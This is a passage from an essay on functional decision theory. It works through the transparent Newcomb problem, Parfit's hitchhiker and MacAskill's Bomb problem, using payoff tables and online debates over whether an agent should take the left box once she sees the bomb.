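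As with the blackmail letter, she doesn't condition on what she sees. Even while looking at a full box, she evaluates taking both by imagining a situation in which the box is probably empty and her body never carries out the output she is considering. MacDermott and colleagues compare six decision theories, which are versions of the evidential, causal and functional approaches with and without conditioning on observations. Agents who follow any of the three theories without conditioning, even the causal one, take one box here because they choose a policy as if they hadn't looked. Agents who follow the other three take both.

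In the full-box version, the predictor forecasts only how she would respond to a full box, so taking the $1,000 when the box is empty can't make a full box less likely. She therefore takes it, so q is 1 and her expected winnings are $990,010, compared with $990,000 for an agent who one-boxes whatever she sees. The $10 difference is $1,000 multiplied by the 1% chance that the predictor wrongly expects her to two-box.

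An agent can follow a hybrid policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, treating an empty box as a sign that the prediction was mistaken. This policy beats unconditional one-boxing but not FDT, because it is the policy that FDT selects. Someone who commits to it in advance gets the same $990,010 on average as an FDT agent. An FDT agent also has no use for the blindfold, since looking is worth $10 to her.

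### When the forecast is about an empty box

In the empty-box version, which is otherwise the same, the predictor instead simulates the agent facing an empty large box. He fills the real one if and only if he predicts that she would take just the empty box, leaving the $1,000. Here ε is the probability that he is wrong about her response to an empty box, again 0.01.

The hybrid policy is now very costly, because the predictor leaves the box empty 99% of the time for an agent who would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while unconditional one-boxing is still worth $990,000. The table gives the expected value of all four policies. It also covers a case where the predictor fills the box only if he predicts one-boxing in both situations. In that case, ε is the 1% chance that he is wrong about whether she would one-box in both.

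| Policy | Forecast of response to a full box | Forecast of response to an empty box | One-boxing required in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Both whatever she sees | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The hybrid policy fails in the empty-box version because its exception for the predictor's mistakes makes his prediction correct. An unconditional one-boxer who sees an empty box knows that the predictor has misjudged her. But if she would always respond to an empty box by taking both boxes to get the $1,000, then he correctly predicted what she would do, and there is no mistake to justify the exception.

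An agent can therefore respond freely to an apparent error only if the prediction doesn't depend on how she would respond to it. It doesn't in the full-box version, where the exception earns $10, but it does in the empty-box version, where the exception costs $979,010. With an infallible predictor, the exception would earn nothing in the full-box version and cost $999,000 in the empty-box version. In the empty-box version, the exception leaves her better off only if the predictor is wrong more than 49.97% of the time, which would make his forecasts at best barely better than a coin toss.

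FDT also selects the best policy in the empty-box version, which is to take both boxes when the large box is full and only the large box when it is empty. The prediction no longer depends on what the agent does with a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the extra $1,000 when she sees the million. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, which is $990 more than she would expect from unconditional one-boxing. The gain was only $10 in the full-box version; it is larger here because she sees a full box 99% of the time. The same policy made every prediction false under the loosely stated rule. A stipulation forbidding it would deprive both FDT agents and agents who commit of their best option.

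An agent can reach the same policies by reasoning about the simulation. If the predictor's simulation is detailed enough to have the agent's experiences, an agent in the situation he simulates can't be sure she is real. If she is simulated, her choice decides whether the real box gets the million. An agent in the other situation knows she is real and can take both boxes. This reasoning works only if the simulated agent cares how much the real one wins.

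The act form of FDT finds the best policy in both versions because the forecast depends on a single response. When the predictor requires one-boxing in both situations, the act form can go wrong as it did with the red and green cards. Suppose an agent who uses it expects that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. When she sees a full one, she takes both, because two-boxing averages $11,000 and one-boxing averages $10,990. If she expects to take both on seeing a full box, she also takes both on seeing an empty one, because one-boxing would then average $10,010 and two-boxing $11,000. Her expectations are correct, and she averages $11,000. An agent who committed in advance to one-boxing in both situations, or who used the policy form, would average $990,000.

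The agent may not know what the predictor simulates. Suppose she thinks he uses either the full-box or the empty-box rule. By choosing the hybrid policy over unconditional one-boxing, she stands to gain $10 under the full-box rule and lose $979,010 under the empty-box rule, so the hybrid policy is worth choosing only if she puts the chance of the empty-box rule below about 1 in 98,000. The opposite exception, taking both boxes only if the large one is full, is worth choosing only if she is about 99.9% sure of the empty-box rule. Between these two probabilities, FDT recommends one-boxing whatever she sees, and so would anyone advising her on what to commit to.

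### The objection from what the agent can see

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the problem think it is rational to take both boxes. Schwarz calls one-boxing here an insane recommendation. He compares agents who face the same boxes, and by that comparison CDT agents get more money than FDT agents whether the large box is full or empty.

His description doesn't specify which situation the predictor forecasts, and each half of his claim holds in only one version. In the full-box version, an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000, as a CDT agent would, so she does worse only when the box is full. In the empty-box version, she takes both boxes when she sees the million and does worse only when the large box is empty. She then knowingly leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. This happens 1% of the time, and it is harder to accept than settling for a million.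 In the Bomb problem, the agent gives up her life instead of $1,000, which is harder still to accept.

Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe such choices. They often write as though an FDT agent considers what would happen if she took a given act. But if she can see that the large box is empty, he says, the natural answer in ordinary English is that she would get an empty box. He recommends that they say only that she supposes that the FDT procedure gives a certain output. This is good advice, and their formula already follows it, since it intervenes on the procedure's output. The new wording leaves the expected values the same, but it makes it plainer that FDT recommends an act partly because of situations that the agent can see she isn't in, which Schwarz considers irrelevant to her choice.

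### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case named after Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if the driver expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Many people who would take both boxes think the traveller should pay once she is in the city, even though paying is like taking only one box.

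CDT and EDT agents don't pay, for the same reasons they wouldn't fill Ben's tank. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent pays, and the driver usually takes her. Suppose the driver has probability ε = 1% of being wrong about whether the traveller would pay, and count being left behind as zero. A policy of paying is then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

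Yudkowsky and Soares call this case precisely equivalent to the transparent boxes. Adding the traveller's initial $1,000 to every outcome gives values of $990,010 and $11,000. In the full-box version, these are the values of the two policies that take both boxes when the large one is empty. The other two policies have no counterpart, because a traveller left in the desert has no further choice to make.

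Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some people pay the driver but take both boxes either because the visible $1,000 stands out in one story and the prospect of death in the other, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying a rescuer. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if betrayal is the explanation, the intuition may be sound, because someone who has promised to pay the person who saved her life has a reason to pay that doesn't apply to leaving money in a box. The hitchhiker case supports one-boxing only if people still want to pay after setting gratitude and promises aside, and fewer people may want to then.

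The case also gives the traveller no way to make an exception for the predictor's mistakes. If the driver abandons someone who would have paid, the traveller may realise it but can do nothing about it. If she rescues someone who won't pay, the city looks just as it does after a correct rescue, and the only difference is what the traveller does next. The traveller therefore can't decide whether to pay by following a policy of paying after correct rescues and refusing after mistaken ones, because the rescue is a mistake only if the traveller refuses.

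The case would be different if the traveller had climbed into the back of the truck and the driver had taken her to the city without noticing. The traveller would know this, and the driver's forecast was only about travellers the driver agrees to carry. The traveller could therefore have a policy of paying after an agreed ride and keeping the $1,000 after an unnoticed one without making the driver less likely to offer her a ride.

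## The Bomb problem: take Left unless there is a bomb in it

An agent who knows that the predictor has misjudged her, and still leaves $1,000 beside an empty box, loses little. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a similar choice that kills her. The proposal to follow FDT except when the predictor has erred comes from an argument about his case.

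### A bomb, a fee and a note

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes that box, the bomb will go off and she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and nothing there if he predicted Left. His failure rate is one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴). He left a note saying that he had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

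The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again. She can't earn a reputation by taking Left or benefit from the habit in a later game, so any reason to take Left must come from this one prediction.

CDT and EDT agents take Right because they can see the bomb in Left, and nothing they do now will remove it or give them evidence that it isn't there. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's procedure returned "Left", it would have returned "Left" in the simulation too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He finds this recommendation less plausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives.

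He doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. FDT's advice can depend on this, so suppose she sees the same bomb and note that the real agent would see if the predictor predicted Right. Let ε be the probability that the predictor is wrong about which box the agent would take on seeing them, and suppose ε is the same whatever her policy.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected value to make that choice. An FDT agent who takes Left breaks the principle. MacAskill defends the assumption of certainty by saying that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and he adds that a similar principle would cover near certainty, for those who think nobody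 should be completely certain of an empirical fact.

Guaranteed Payoffs forbids Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver once she is safely in the city, even though the principle sounds like a truism. A commenter on MacAskill's post gives another example, in which a good predictor offers an agent $2 if she wins a fair coin toss, in return for $1 if she loses. Either of them can back out after the toss, and he will pay only if he predicts that she would have paid. Once she has lost, backing out is certain to save her $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it. If the predictor foresees this, he won't pay when she wins, so the bet is worth nothing to her. It would be worth an average of 50 cents to someone with a policy of paying.

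Anyone who uses the principle against FDT in the Bomb problem must therefore also apply it to the hitchhiker and the bet, or explain why they are different. MacAskill applies it consistently. He suggests evaluating acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own causal effects, and calls this view global CDT. On this view, it may be best to be the sort of person who pays the driver, even if paying is wrong. Schwarz makes much the same distinction between a profitable disposition and a rational act.

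Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, replies that the distinction doesn't protect CDT, because CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory. This slightly overstates the case, because Son of CDT resembles an FDT agent only when the predictor's information is recent enough for the rewrite to influence it.

Demski also thinks FDT maximises expected utility by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. MacAskill objects that this would be foolish. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and likes hummus better. By her old probabilities avocado is the better choice, yet she should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that the agent should use the old probabilities to rank policies. Even before the tasting, "choose whichever I turn out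 to like" was a better policy than "choose avocado regardless". This seems right, and choosing a policy by the old probabilities usually gives the same advice as choosing an act by the updated ones. The advice differs only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she would observe something else, as it does when a predictor simulates her response to a bomb.

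Demski's other complaint is that MacAskill describes the problem only from the point where the bomb is already there. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have a definite process in mind that puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do across all the situations that process can produce. If only the situation with the bomb mattered, the error rate and the simulation would be irrelevant. MacAskill can accept this, because he claims that they stop mattering once the agent can see the bomb.

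### A challenge to find something better

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that Left is the right choice. An agent who would take Left finds a bomb there only once in a trillion trillion games and otherwise keeps her $100. Heighn cites a comment on MacAskill's post that compares condemning FDT for this one case to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

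Said Achmiz, the most persistent critic in the discussion under the post, rejects the comparison because the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded, whereas the agent knows about the bomb when she chooses. He objects only to taking Left when the agent can see the bomb. If the boxes stayed closed until after the choice, he says, taking Left would be perfectly reasonable, since people take greater risks whenever they cross a street.

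Heighn asked Achmiz for any strategy that would do better than FDT if the agent committed to it before the prediction. Achmiz proposed following FDT, except that the agent takes Right if the predictor makes a mistake and there is a bomb in Left. This hybrid policy seems to save the agent $100 in all the ordinary cases, as FDT does, and to keep it from burning in the exceptional one.

Another commenter replied that this agent would almost certainly have to pay the $100, because she would take Right on seeing a bomb, so the predictor would predict Right and put a bomb in Left. The commenter added that this argument assumes the predictor is forecasting how she will respond to his note, which MacAskill's statement doesn't specify, and that without this assumption an FDT agent would take Right too.

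On that assumption, the reply is correct, and the exception fails as it did in the empty-box version of the transparent Newcomb problem. The bomb proves only that the predictor predicted Right. Achmiz treated it as proof of an error, but an agent with the hybrid policy takes Right on seeing the bomb, so the prediction is correct.

The hybrid policy makes the same choices here as CDT and EDT agents, who take Left when it is empty, because it is free, and Right when they see a bomb. Adding the exception to FDT therefore removes its disagreement with CDT and EDT in this problem. The policy also undermines a common defence of FDT, that nobody should worry about a scene that almost never occurs, because the scene is rare only for agents who would take Left. An agent who would take Right sees a bomb nearly every time.

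### What each policy costs

Let V here be the cost of burning to death, in dollars, and f the fee for taking Right. The agent may or may not see a bomb, and she can take either box in each case, so she has four possible policies.

If she always takes Left, she loses nothing when the predictor is right. He errs with probability ε, and then a bomb kills her, so her expected loss is εV. If she always takes Right, she pays f whatever he predicts. With the hybrid policy, she pays f when he correctly predicts that a bomb would make her take Right, and nothing when he errs and leaves the box empty, so her expected loss is (1 − ε)f.

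The contrary policy is to take Right if there is no bomb and Left if there is one. If the prediction is correct, Left is empty and she pays f to take Right. If it is mistaken, Left contains a bomb and she dies taking it. The average cost is (1 − ε)f + εV. The corresponding policy was the best one in the empty-box version of the transparent Newcomb problem, but here taking Right when Left is safe only wastes $100. Soares, who joined the discussion under Heighn's post, said he might take Right in that case only if the predictor rewarded people for exposing a flaw in his predictions.

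The table uses V = $1,000,000 and f = $100.

| Policy | Average cost | With ε = 10⁻²⁴ | With ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | εV | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10,000 |
| Always Right | f | $100 | $100 |
| Hybrid: Left if no bomb, Right if bomb | (1 − ε)f | just under $100 | $99 |
| Contrary: Right if no bomb, Left if bomb | (1 − ε)f + εV | just over $100 | $10,099 |

The hybrid policy always costs less than taking Right regardless, and always taking Left costs less than the contrary policy, which leaves always Left and the hybrid. Always Left costs less than the hybrid when εV < (1 − ε)f, that is, when ε is below f/(V + f). With these figures the threshold is 1 in 10,001. With MacAskill's error rate, always Left would cost less unless death cost more than about $10²⁶.

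On this reading, Achmiz's proposal never beats FDT. It costs almost $100 more than FDT's policy when the predictor is as good as MacAskill says, and when ε is above the threshold, FDT selects the same hybrid policy.

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to be bound before the prediction. Here she would pay nearly $100 for a device that forced her to take Left whatever she saw. She would accept a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death to save money, as Achmiz is willing to do when the boxes are closed.

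Tossing a coin would not help either, because MacAskill's predictor runs one simulation and looks at what it does. If the agent would take Left with probability 0.51 on seeing a bomb, and the simulation made its own random draw, there would be a 49% chance of a bomb and, if there was one, a 51% chance that she took Left anyway. With no other errors, that policy would cost about $250,000 on average. If the predictor instead predicted whichever act was likelier, he would leave Left empty, and her small remaining risk would fall by nearly half. FDT would then choose the mixture, as it did in Newcomb's problem.

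### Smaller stakes and doubtful predictors

The bomb makes these costs hard to judge by intuition. One commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning whoever presses it to death. Most people wouldn't press it, though they take bigger risks for smaller rewards. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If ε is 1%, always taking Left then costs $10 on average and the hybrid policy costs $99. MacAskill's objection still applies, because an agent who sees the fine in Left could save $900 by taking Right. But knowingly paying a fine that one accepted as a small risk seems much less outrageous than knowingly burning to death.

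As in Newcomb's problem, the calculations assume that the predictor is equally accurate whatever the agent's policy. Almost everyone who sees a bomb would take Right, so a predictor who always predicts Right could have the record MacAskill describes, but an agent who always takes Left would then certainly die. A participant in the discussion under Heighn's post stated explicitly that the accuracy has to be a lasting feature of the predictor, rather than of the agents he happened to meet. Soares thought the problem too vague about which observations are supposed to convince the agent of this lasting accuracy.

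A real person facing these boxes would have good reason to doubt the story. An agent who had played once a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in two million of seeing a 10⁻²⁴ error, so no actual record could establish such a rate. Suppose she thinks beforehand that there is some probability d that Left will hold a bomb whatever she would do, perhaps because the predictor is a fraud. Always taking Left then has an expected loss of at least dV, compared with about f for the hybrid policy. If d is greater than about 1 in 10,000, she should take Right on seeing the bomb, according to FDT. Achmiz says that he would trust his eyes before claims about a long-dead predictor, and for almost any real person FDT would lead to the same choice as his. This makes FDT less dangerous in practice but doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that she has no such doubts.

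### If death is infinitely bad

Achmiz also asked why he should put a finite value on his life. If V is infinite, εV is infinite for any ε above zero, so always taking Left and the contrary policy both have infinite expected cost. Always taking Right costs f and the hybrid policy costs (1 − ε)f on average, so FDT selects the hybrid policy. Heighn agreed that an FDT agent who valued her life infinitely would take Right.

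But as Heighn pointed out, an infinite V makes nearly every other choice impossible to evaluate, because almost any act carries some chance of death. If the agent has even a slight chance of a fatal accident while taking Right, all four policies have infinite cost and she can't rank them. She could avoid this by comparing policies first by their chance of death and using money only to break ties. She would then prefer the hybrid policy as long as it was safer, but she would also refuse to cross a street for $100 if staying put was safer.

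Achmiz doesn't seem to have such preferences. He accepts the gamble when the boxes are closed, which makes sense only if he values his life at less than about $10²⁶. So his disagreement with Heighn must be about whether seeing the bomb changes what the agent should do.

### Once the bomb is in view

Achmiz argues that a theory that recommends taking Left is wrong, however well its followers do in other games. The boxes are open, the predictor is dead, and the agent will die if she takes Left. Nothing prevents her from taking Right, which would save her life.

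Heighn's answers are not entirely consistent. He maintains that Left is the correct decision, but he also says that if he saw the bomb he would take Right, because the predictor's model of him must already have taken Right. Achmiz replied that in that case they agreed. But when the predictor is fallible, FDT recommends taking Left even after seeing the bomb, and an agent who follows it burns once in a trillion trillion games. Heighn is right that an agent who doesn't know her own policy, and sees a bomb, should expect to take Right, but that expectation gives her no reason to take it.

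Another participant claimed that if the agent takes Left, the bomb was never there. Achmiz asked what would happen if the agent intended to take Right, as even a perfect predictor had foreseen, but a cosmic ray hit her brain and made her take Left. Presumably she would burn. The physical act of taking Left doesn't remove a bomb, and it is correlated with an empty box only when it comes from the policy that the predictor modelled.

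A more careful version of the participant's point is that a policy also covers observations the agent will never make. A computer program may have a definite output for the input "green sky" even if nobody ever enters it, and someone who has studied the program can act on that output. Similarly, the predictor uses the agent's response to a bomb whether or not she ever sees a real one. When defenders of FDT ask what she should do on seeing a bomb, they are asking which response her policy should include for that case, without assuming that it happens. Achmiz assumes that it does. MacAskill states that there is a bomb in the box, which favours Achmiz's reading.

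Soares argues that the wording can't be taken literally. The problem describes a predictor who is accurate and who has predicted Right. Soares would take Left, which makes this scene impossible whenever the predictor is accurate. He thinks the dispute is about how to reason from a problem statement that partly contradicts itself.

This is a strong argument if the predictor is infallible, because no agent could then both see the bomb and take Left. Choosing Left would mean that the scene never occurred. If the predictor is fallible, what the statement describes is only improbable for someone like Soares. It happens to him with probability ε, and then he dies. One can give this case very little weight, as in the policy costs above, but Achmiz asks why an agent who knows she is in it should do the same.

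The disagreement is clearer in three games that look the same to the agent at the end. In the first, the host puts a bomb in Left for everybody. In the second, he puts one there only if a random draw with a one in a trillion trillion chance comes up. In the third, which is MacAskill's, whether there is a bomb depends on what the agent would do if she saw one. An FDT agent who sees a bomb takes Right in the first two games, because her policy doesn't affect whether it is there, and takes Left only in MacAskill's. Guaranteed Payoffs gives the same answer in all three, because the boxes and the payoffs are identical. Soares's complaint about missing evidence applies here because she couldn't tell which game she was in by looking around the room.

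### A loan repaid at the cost of one's life

A commenter who disagreed with Achmiz offered an example closer to ordinary promises. A borrower needs $1,000 from Bob and will owe him $1,100 in a year. Bob can't rely on the courts, so the borrower agrees to have a device implanted that will kill him if he doesn't repay on time. He repays the loan and lives. Most people would agree that he may be better off with this arrangement than without the loan.

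The second version has no device, but Bob's psychologists can tell very reliably what the borrower would do in any situation. There is a tiny chance that in a year the borrower will be able to save his life only by spending the $1,100 he owes. Bob will lend only to someone who would repay him even then. The commenter asked whether the borrower would benefit from being such a person. He would if the chance of the fatal situation is below 1 in 2,000, assuming the loan is worth $500 to him after repayment and he values his life at $1,000,000. The limit may be higher, because without the loan he might not have the money to save himself.

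Achmiz said no. He distinguished having to pay up or die, as with the device, from having to pay up and die. The commenter replied that the difference is hard to find, because under both arrangements the borrower repays and lives in all ordinary circumstances and dies in the fatal situation.

Achmiz's other objection, that the loan involves no mistaken prediction, is better. The borrower who repays at the cost of his life has at least had the loan, but an agent who takes the bomb has gained nothing from her policy, because the predictor misjudged her. Achmiz says he would pay Parfit's driver for the same reason, since the driver has saved his life in exchange for a sum worth much less.

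Counterfactual mugging separates the two differences. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, she has received nothing and never will, yet the predictor has made no mistake. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Someone who would pay here can't object to taking Left with the bomb in it on the ground that the agent has had no benefit. Someone who would pay Parfit's driver but refuse to pay here probably cares about what he owes the driver, as Achmiz seems to, rather than about the value of the policy.

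### Could she be the simulation?

More recent defences of FDT question whether the agent knows that the bomb is real. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post of 21 August 2025, argues that MacAskill is wrong to say that she takes Left in full knowledge that she will burn. The predictor simulated her, and the simulated agent sees what the real one sees, so she can't tell which she is. If she is the simulated one, taking Left leads the predictor to leave that box empty, which saves the real agent $100.

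The post supports this with an example in which someone wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a fair coin. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. Asking whether she should take it given tails makes no sense, because she can't know that the coin landed tails. According to the post, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what to do given that the bomb is real.

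The argument works if we assume that the simulated agent sees a bomb. An agent who always takes Left is certain to see one in the simulation but sees a real one only with probability ε, so most bombs she sees are simulated. But FDT recommends Left even where this argument doesn't apply. A commenter under the post supposes that the predictor deduces the agent's choice by analysing her brain, without simulating her. She then can't be a simulation, but the expected loss from each policy is the same.

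The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes two further objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June 2026). First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows from her own experience that she is real. Second, if she were a simulation and cared only about herself, she would have no reason to save the real agent $100. These are good reasons not to rest the case for Left on her uncertainty about whether she is the simulation, and FDT's formula doesn't need that uncertainty.

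A commenter under MacAskill's post had already raised the point about selfishness, describing an agent who cares only about whichever individual she happens to be. Taking Right saves her life if she is real, and she has nothing to lose if she is simulated, because the simulation ends when she chooses. She therefore takes Right. Another commenter replied that the same agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. The first agreed, but said that since she hadn't bound herself, it might still be rational for her to take Right.

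### Rare cases and useful dispositions

A reader of the 2026 post argued that it is unfair to judge a theory by a case that would not arise in a million lifetimes. The reader said one could defend buying a $100 lottery ticket with a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1,000,000 in the same way, by describing only the occasion when it wins. Another reader answered that the agent can see the bomb, and that someone who could see that her ticket would win should certainly buy it. This answer shows that the lottery is a poor analogy, but it doesn't show that the agent should take Right, because which ticket wins, unlike where the bomb is, doesn't depend on a prediction of what someone would choose.

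Bentham's Bulldog replied that a theory of rational action has to give the right answer in every case, however rare. He also gives an example in which the painful outcome is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes only those who he expects will cut off one of their own legs, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth W and losing the leg reduces that value by C, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999(W − C) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001W. FDT therefore recommends cutting unless the leg is worth almost as much as all of life after waking.

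This case is more troubling for FDT than the loan. In one respect it is also more troubling than the bomb, since the predictor hasn't erred and one can't dismiss the case as a freak accident. The agent has made no promise, and her sacrifice repays nobody, so the reasons that make it seem decent to pay Parfit's driver are missing. The only reason left to cut is that the policy had value before the prediction, and many people who would pay the driver will not find that sufficient. A supporter of FDT can reply that people who wouldn't cut almost never wake up.

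Bentham's Bulldog doesn't dispute that reply. He grants that something like FDT may describe useful dispositions, and denies only that a useful disposition makes every act it produces rational. MacAskill takes the same view. Neither offers a policy that would have served the agent better if she had adopted it before the prediction. Achmiz tried to, but if the predictor simulates her facing the bomb, his policy costs her almost the whole $100.

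## The Bomb problem under other stipulations

Achmiz's hybrid policy is to take Left unless there is a bomb in it. This costs the agent almost $100 if the predictor simulates her facing the bomb, but MacAskill never says that the predictor does so. The reader has to decide what the simulated agent sees, which forecast the predictor makes when either forecast would come true, and which agents the failure rate covers. These details can change which policy is best, even if death always costs V = $1,000,000 and taking Right always costs f = $100.

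### What the original wording leaves open

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, called the example underdefined because the predictor both forecasts the agent's choice and tells her the forecast. Armstrong says that if the predictor simulated her as she read that he had predicted Right, she should take Left, because by the stated odds she is almost certainly the simulation. If the predictor didn't simulate her and she knows that he predicted Right, she should take Right. Armstrong compares her to someone who wakes up in the middle of Parfit's hitchhiker problem, after the driver has decided to save them, and has to decide whether to pay.

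FDT's advice depends on whether the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Armstrong is right to ask how the predictor reached his forecast, but whether he ran a simulation doesn't determine this. He can take her response to a bomb into account by analysing her brain without simulating her, and a simulation that puts her in front of an empty box leaves that response out.

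In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied (2026) rewrites the case as "Bomb*", citing Armstrong's comment as the reason. In this version, a long-dead predictor called Omega has forecast what the agent would choose if she saw a bomb in Left, and his failure rate in that situation is 10⁻²⁴. Schmied leaves out the note, and also the simulation, which he considers unnecessary. Right contains a glitter bomb, so an agent who takes it must spend several hours cleaning instead of paying $100.

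In Bomb*, FDT recommends Left as long as the agent would accept a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. Critics of FDT should prefer this version, because nobody can avoid the uncomfortable recommendation by choosing a convenient reading. But Bomb* is only one way of completing MacAskill's description, and FDT recommends Right under some of the others.

### The simulated agent sees an empty box

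Suppose the predictor simulates the agent finding Left empty. He puts a bomb in the real Left box if the simulated agent takes Right, and leaves it empty if she takes Left. Let ε be the probability that he is wrong about what she would do if she found Left empty.

An agent with the hybrid policy takes Left in the simulation, so she finds a bomb only if the predictor errs, in which case she pays $100 and lives. An agent who always takes Left finds a bomb equally rarely, but it kills her. The contrary policy, which is to take Right if Left is empty and Left if there is a bomb, now gets the agent killed. The simulated agent takes Right, so the predictor plants a bomb, and the real agent takes Left and dies.

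| Policy | Average cost | With ε = 10⁻²⁴ | With ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | εV | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10,000 |
| Always Right | f | $100 | $100 |
| Hybrid: Left if no bomb, Right if bomb | εf | $10⁻²² | $1 |
| Contrary: Right if no bomb, Left if bomb | (1 − ε)V + εf | just under $1,000,000 | $990,001 |

The hybrid policy does best of the four at any error rate below 100%. So Achmiz's proposal beats always taking Left, but it doesn't beat FDT, which recommends the same policy. The predictor ran the agent's procedure on an empty box and never on a bomb. Changing the procedure's output for a bomb would therefore leave the forecast the same and affect only whether the agent survives the predictor's mistake. For the same reason, FDT takes the $1,000 beside an empty box when the forecast was about a full one.

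A commenter on MacAskill's post reached this conclusion using updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that chooses a policy by the agent's original probabilities. The commenter reasoned that if an agent would take Left on finding it empty but sees a bomb there, the predictor must have made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. Another commenter replied that the agent is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor, but should take Right anyway. If the box is empty in the simulation, Right is the better choice under both explanations, so she doesn't need to decide between them. On this reading, MacAskill's claim that following FDT would kill her is false.

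FDT still recommends Left to an agent who trusts the predictor's accuracy but doesn't know what he simulated, unless she is almost certain that he didn't simulate a bomb. Let p be her probability that he did. The hybrid policy costs her about pf, or $100 times p, and always taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁸, so the hybrid is better only if p is below about 10⁻²⁰. Even if p is one in a billion billion, she should take Left according to FDT. Such a small probability can matter only because the stipulated error rate is even smaller. An ordinary doubt about the predictor's accuracy would outweigh it and lead her to take Right.

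### A forecast that only has to come true

One commenter on MacAskill's post complained that the prediction looks circular. To forecast the agent's choice, the predictor has to know whether she will find the note, but whether she finds it depends on his forecast. The predictor can avoid the circle by fixing what the simulated agent sees, as above, or by testing each forecast in turn. He supposes he has predicted Right, so there is a bomb in Left, and works out what she would do on seeing it. If she would take Right, the forecast would come true and he can use it. He tests a forecast of Left the same way, with Left empty.

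If an agent takes the same box whatever the prediction, only a prediction of that box can be correct. An agent with the contrary policy takes Left if the predictor predicts Right and Right if he predicts Left, so no prediction of her choice can be correct.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) describes a similar character. A machine predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next, as long as they haven't seen its prediction. Bob is a rebel who does something only if others put the probability that he will do it below 50%. Once the researchers show Bob the machine's prediction, either the prediction is wrong or Bob fails to rebel. Askell argues more generally that three things can't all be true: one process always predicts accurately, another always does the opposite of what it receives as a prediction about itself, and the second receives its prediction from the first.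 This holds even with complete information about Bob and no randomness in how he decides.

Askell suggests accepting that accurate prediction is sometimes impossible, and not worrying much about it, because in these cases the prediction itself influences what the person does. Open boxes create such a case, because the agent can read the forecast from what is in Left, so no predictor can have an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ for every possible policy. If the forecast must come true, the problem must either exclude agents with the contrary policy or add a rule for them. Leaving this out does little harm here, because the contrary policy costs at least $100 whatever the predictor does.

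The hybrid policy raises the opposite difficulty, because both forecasts would come true. If the predictor predicts Left, the agent finds the Left box empty and takes it. If he predicts Right, she finds a bomb in Left and takes Right. Since both forecasts would be accurate, he needs another way to choose between them. A careless programmer might settle this by accident. A program that tests "Left" first and stops at the first forecast that would come true would never plant a bomb for her, while one that tests "Right" first always would.

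Let q be the probability that an agent with the hybrid policy finds a bomb, for whatever reason. She pays $100 when she finds one and never dies, so her expected cost is qf. Let ε here be the probability that the predictor wrongly forecasts the choice of an agent who always takes Left, which kills that agent. The expected cost of always taking Left is therefore εV. The hybrid policy is better only if q is below εV/f, which is 10⁻²⁰ with MacAskill's error rate.

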